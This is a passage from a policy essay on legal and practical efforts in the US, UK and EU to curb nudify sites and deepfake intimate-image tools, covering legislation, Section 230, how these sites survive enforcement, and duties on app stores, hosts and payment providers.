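| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish or threaten to publish; platforms that ignore valid requests | Only if someone threatens to publish it | Fully in effect since 19 May 2026 |

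The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026. An EU authority can pursue a company without having to identify an individual who deserves prison, whereas a British prosecutor can threaten prison for an individual to whom a small fine would mean little.

Ministers also announced in January that they would make the two creation offences "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms have to take active steps against priority offences instead of waiting for complaints.

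### Obstacles in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't make it a crime to supply a tool. Daffalla and colleagues concluded that American law offers few ways to restrict software that can make synthetic nonconsensual intimate imagery, which leaves Apple and Google to do much of the restricting.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used existing law on unfair business practices to sue the operators of 16 nudify websites. The sites had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year, or about 33 million a month. By mid-2025 one operator had settled, and ten sites were offline or unavailable in California. But the ten largest nudify sites alone had more than 38 million visits in October 2026. Traffic estimates are rough, and some of the growth may come from products that didn't exist in 2024, but the comparison gives no sign of a lasting fall.

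In 2026, Minnesota passed a law aimed at the tools. The bill that state senator Erin Maye Quade introduced in 2025 would have required operators to disable undressing features for people in Minnesota, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Penalties that large could worry a company with American assets, but an operator with no known address might ignore them.

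A state law of this kind has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech, including pictures and in many cases software. Critics of the Minnesota bill thought its definitions were too broad. Maye Quade answered that it regulated conduct, the act of undressing somebody, and not speech. Her position has some support from a 2020 ruling in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing genuine intimate images, even under the strictest test that courts apply to limits on speech. But that law protected private information, which a fake doesn't reveal. It also punished people for what they shared, whereas a tool ban applies before anybody has made a particular picture and may affect consenting adults. A law that exempted pictures made with the depicted person's consent would be easier to defend because it would leave most legitimate uses alone.

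Section 230 is the other main obstacle to state laws and private lawsuits. It protects a service only against claims over information that someone else provided. Anyone who helps create or develop the information counts as a provider of it, so the dispute is about who creates a synthetic nude.

It seems fairly clear that a nudify site helps create the pictures, so it could lose its immunity under Section 230. The customer supplies a clothed photo and presses a button, and the operator's software draws everything that makes the picture intimate. A menu of sexual acts strengthens the comparison with Roommates.com, the precedent for saying that a service could lose its immunity because of suggestive design. The comparison is weaker for a face-swap app, where the user supplies both the face and the nude body and the software only combines them. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies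 to AI-generated pictures, so neither operators nor victims can be sure whether operators are immune.

Because Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, Congress wouldn't need to amend it to make supplying a nudify tool a crime, as Britain has done. The First Amendment would still apply to such a law.

### Why sites survive enforcement

A nudify website is easy to replace because its valuable parts (the model, the customer list and the payment arrangements) don't depend on a particular web address. An operator who loses a domain can register another, copy the site to it and announce the move on Telegram. Some sites also share a model, and the payment pages that Bellingcat compared suggest that some share an operator.

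Bot Mutiny describes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 apps and domains that posed as everyday products, such as pet-photo and workout tools, and loaded sexual deepfake generators only under certain conditions. A store reviewer who opened one of these apps under other conditions would have seen only the everyday product. Apple removed 19 of the apps. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, but the network evidently outlived that ban.

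A site that withdraws from a country can also return under a new owner, as three services did in Australia. They came back with age checks, so enforcement did change the product. An authority that doesn't know who owns a site can't force even that change.

Yet many of the sites depend on large technology companies. Cloudflare, an American company, served 58% of the sites in ISD's sample. It sits between a website and its visitors, delivers pages faster and blocks attacks. It also hides the address of the server where the site runs, which helps operators who don't want to be found. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and they saw adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of them.

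That concentration could make enforcement easier, because an authority that can't find an operator in another country can write to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare refused service, many of these sites would have to find a replacement at once, and some would be exposed to attacks or slow down badly. However, operators chose Cloudflare because it is cheap and good, and other companies sell similar services. When card companies closed their accounts, operators found other ways to take payments, and they would probably respond to a loss of Cloudflare's service in the same way. They would lose time and customers, but the more determined ones would return.

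The most encouraging precedent is Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that closed after one company withdrew an essential service. But the forum had accumulated videos and members over years, and these are hard to move. A nudify site has no community and needs only a working upload page to start again.

### What happened on three forums

Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who found that new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums. The regulation was presumably the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose criminal provisions took effect in May 2025.

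The result is plausible because most forum users are anonymous, many may live outside the United States, and in the first months few could have known anyone the police had caught. It is also consistent with the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected, all from after the Act became law. Without earlier figures, their data can't show a change, but people were still posting.

Even so, a forum study is a weak test of what a ban on tools could do. The 2025 provisions punished people who published images but did not stop companies from selling the tools. Forum members are among the most committed makers of these images, and many know how to run a model on their own computers. A schoolboy who uses an app on impulse might respond quite differently to a law or, more likely, to the app no longer working.

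The timing also makes the law's effect hard to measure. Mr. Deepfakes closed two weeks before the Act became law, and if some of its users moved to the three forums, the added activity could have masked a drop caused by the law. Better software was also arriving throughout the period. The finding is therefore good evidence that the law did not cause activity to collapse, but only weak evidence that it deterred nobody.

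### Duties for the companies in between

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to enforce the ban fully and go beyond it. They propose requiring app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also recommend a "failure to prevent" liability like the one in British bribery law, under which a company is responsible for an offence connected with its business unless it took proper steps to stop it.

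Their evidence comes from a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. The phrase "associated with" is broad, and only eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. In 37 cases, the search found old entries whose content somebody may have removed, or which may never have contained more than a famous name to attract searches. The full set of categories adds up to more than 50 because some members fall into more than one.

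The most useful finding for designing a law is that 22 members' names appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside links to nudify tools. These pages make it easier for someone who wants an abusive image of a particular woman to create one. But the pages themselves may neither host nor make such images, so a removal rule would have nothing to remove and a ban on AI systems doesn't obviously apply.

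Duties on intermediaries have two advantages over a ban on the tools alone. Intermediaries are few and easy to find, and they have money and reputations to lose. They can also act before an authority has identified a tool's operator. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps within days of an investigation by a small nonprofit, a response no regulator has matched.

A web host or registrar can usually only cut off a whole site, not remove one abusive function from it. That does little harm when the site exists to undress people in photos, but it would be disproportionate for a social network or a general photo editor. Private companies facing heavy liability also tend to refuse anyone who looks risky, and sex workers and sellers of lawful adult material already have trouble keeping payment accounts. A duty to act on a specific notice would do less damage than a general duty to check customers,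 which could make this problem worse.

The ban gives intermediaries a definition to work from. Under the Digital Services Act, illegal content includes offers of illegal products and services, and platforms of every size must act on it once they know about it. A listing for a banned nudify app should now count as illegal content in the EU, even if the listing shows no nudity. Before December, a store could treat the same listing as a matter of taste or store policy.

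Without help from intermediaries, the ban's effect probably depends on the product. Many developers of dual-use apps are easy to identify and contact and have a harmless main business, and several added safeguards as soon as the Tech Transparency Project wrote to them. A legal duty should lead more of them to do the same, including those whose apps nobody has tested yet. The operators of dedicated nudify sites have much less reason to obey, because complying would remove most of what they sell. I expect that losing Cloudflare, a payment route and a place in Google's results in the same week would do more to stop them than a fine.

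Shultz and colleagues found 26 members of the European Parliament whose names still appeared in indexed records of domains that had gone offline, for example after a seizure. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it. This would be an easy place to start, because Google would not have to judge whether a picture is fake or whether anyone consented. The authorities would already have decided that the site should close.
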